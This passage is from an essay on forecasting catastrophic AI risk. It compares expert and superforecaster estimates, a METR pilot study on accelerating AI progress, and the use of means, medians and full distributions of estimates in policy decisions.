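The experts, whose average estimate of extinction by 2100 was 17%, tended to value questions about concrete harms and about whether developers had managed to align AI (make it pursue the goals they intend), while the superforecasters cared mainly about the harms. News of a failure to align an advanced model could therefore raise the experts' estimates while the superforecasters waited for evidence of actual harm. McCaslin and colleagues call this finding tentative, partly because the experts were all highly concerned and the superforecasters relatively sceptical, so the effects of expertise and prior opinion can't be separated.

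All these values depend on what people say they would believe later. Forecasters made many of the estimates quickly, about unlikely events and distant dates, and nobody can check whether they keep to them until questions resolve in 2030. A written commitment is still useful before then, because a forecaster who said an event would triple their estimate should explain why if the event happens and the estimate doesn't change.

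METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, on forecasts of nearer events. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that, before 2029, AI would progress as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. METR measured progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms.

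The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%. Success on RE-Bench, whose problems take people about a day, would have given both groups little new information, because many of the forecasters already expected it by 2027.

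This is one of the few cases in which a practical test would settle most of a disagreement between experts and superforecasters, but the two groups still disagreed about the consequences. For four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of world energy use in one year, the experts' median probabilities were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar factors if progress became three or even ten times as fast.

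Multiplying both groups' estimates by similar factors can widen the gap in percentage points. If both estimates doubled, 0.5% would become 1% and 18% would become 36%, widening the gap from 17.5 points to 35. METR's later estimate for Anthropic, whose range reached three times the historical rate, suggests that forecasters may soon face something like this condition. If they respond as predicted in the pilot, they will agree more about the speed of AI progress but no more than before about its dangers. That prediction is uncertain because the pilot had only 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

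### Decisions that depend on the tail

Governments and companies have to act before these forecasts can be scored, and their decisions can depend on whether they use the median forecast or the mean. Suppose a safeguard would remove a fifth of the risk of a catastrophe and would cost 2% of the value of everything the catastrophe would destroy. It is worth buying if the probability of the catastrophe is above 10%, since a fifth of 10% is 2%. The safeguard is therefore worth buying at the 2023 survey's mean of 16.2% but not at its median of 5%.

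The mean is the appropriate number for someone who treats each respondent as equally likely to be right. The median reduces the influence of careless answers but also of sincere high estimates, which is a serious drawback when those estimates describe the outcome that matters most.

Even a mean leaves out how much forecasters disagree, which a decision-maker needs to know. If everyone on one panel says 10%, while on another a fifth of the members say 50% and the rest say zero, both panels have a mean of 10%. Neither mean justifies a safeguard that is worth adopting only above 15%. But finding out who is right on the divided panel would be valuable, because it has a one in five chance of changing the decision, whereas learning which member to trust on the unanimous panel would change nothing. Keeping the whole distribution therefore shows where research and cheap temporary precautions could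 be worth more than an immediate decision.

The objection is that this gives the most alarmed person too much power. If 99 people say 0.1% and one says 50%, the mean is 0.6%, and the dissenter accounts for more than four fifths of it. Nobody will be able to score the forecast for decades, so a person who wants strict rules can exaggerate the probability without penalty. They can also exaggerate the loss. Counting all future generations among the victims can make the stakes a thousand times as large, which makes the probability needed to justify a given sacrifice a thousand times smaller.

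The geometric mean of odds would instead give that power to the most confident sceptic, and opponents of regulation have as much reason to exaggerate as supporters do.

Limiting each person's influence partly answers the objection, and it works best when the tail consists of a few people. The upper tail in the AI Impacts survey is much larger, at a quarter of respondents. Even if the top tenth of the 2024 respondents had all said 100% and the analysts had discarded their answers, the rest would still average at least 9%. The low response rate may have inflated the tail, and a quarter of a profession can be wrong, but it is hard to argue that a single eccentric forecaster would be setting policy.

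Fixed thresholds make the problem of definitions worse. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, a level that is intolerable under many risk-management frameworks. The organisers counted a million deaths as a catastrophe, but also losses above $100 billion, which a single large hurricane can cause. A policy that takes effect at a 10% chance of catastrophe would treat those outcomes alike.

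How much the disputed probability matters depends on what the safeguard costs. If the safeguard in the earlier example cost 0.02% of what is at stake, it would be worth buying at any probability above 0.1%, a threshold below even the superforecasters' median for extinction. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration similarly wrote that a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

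The XPT participants' choices support the same conclusion. Asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts against the various dangers, both the superforecasters and the experts gave AI the largest share. The exception was dividing $50 billion in a world that had not yet spent anything, where the superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second in the survey after the tournament. But the participants gave up nothing by making these choices. A long halt to AI development would mean giving up a great deal, and forecasts of 0.38% and 3% could well lead to opposite decisions about it.
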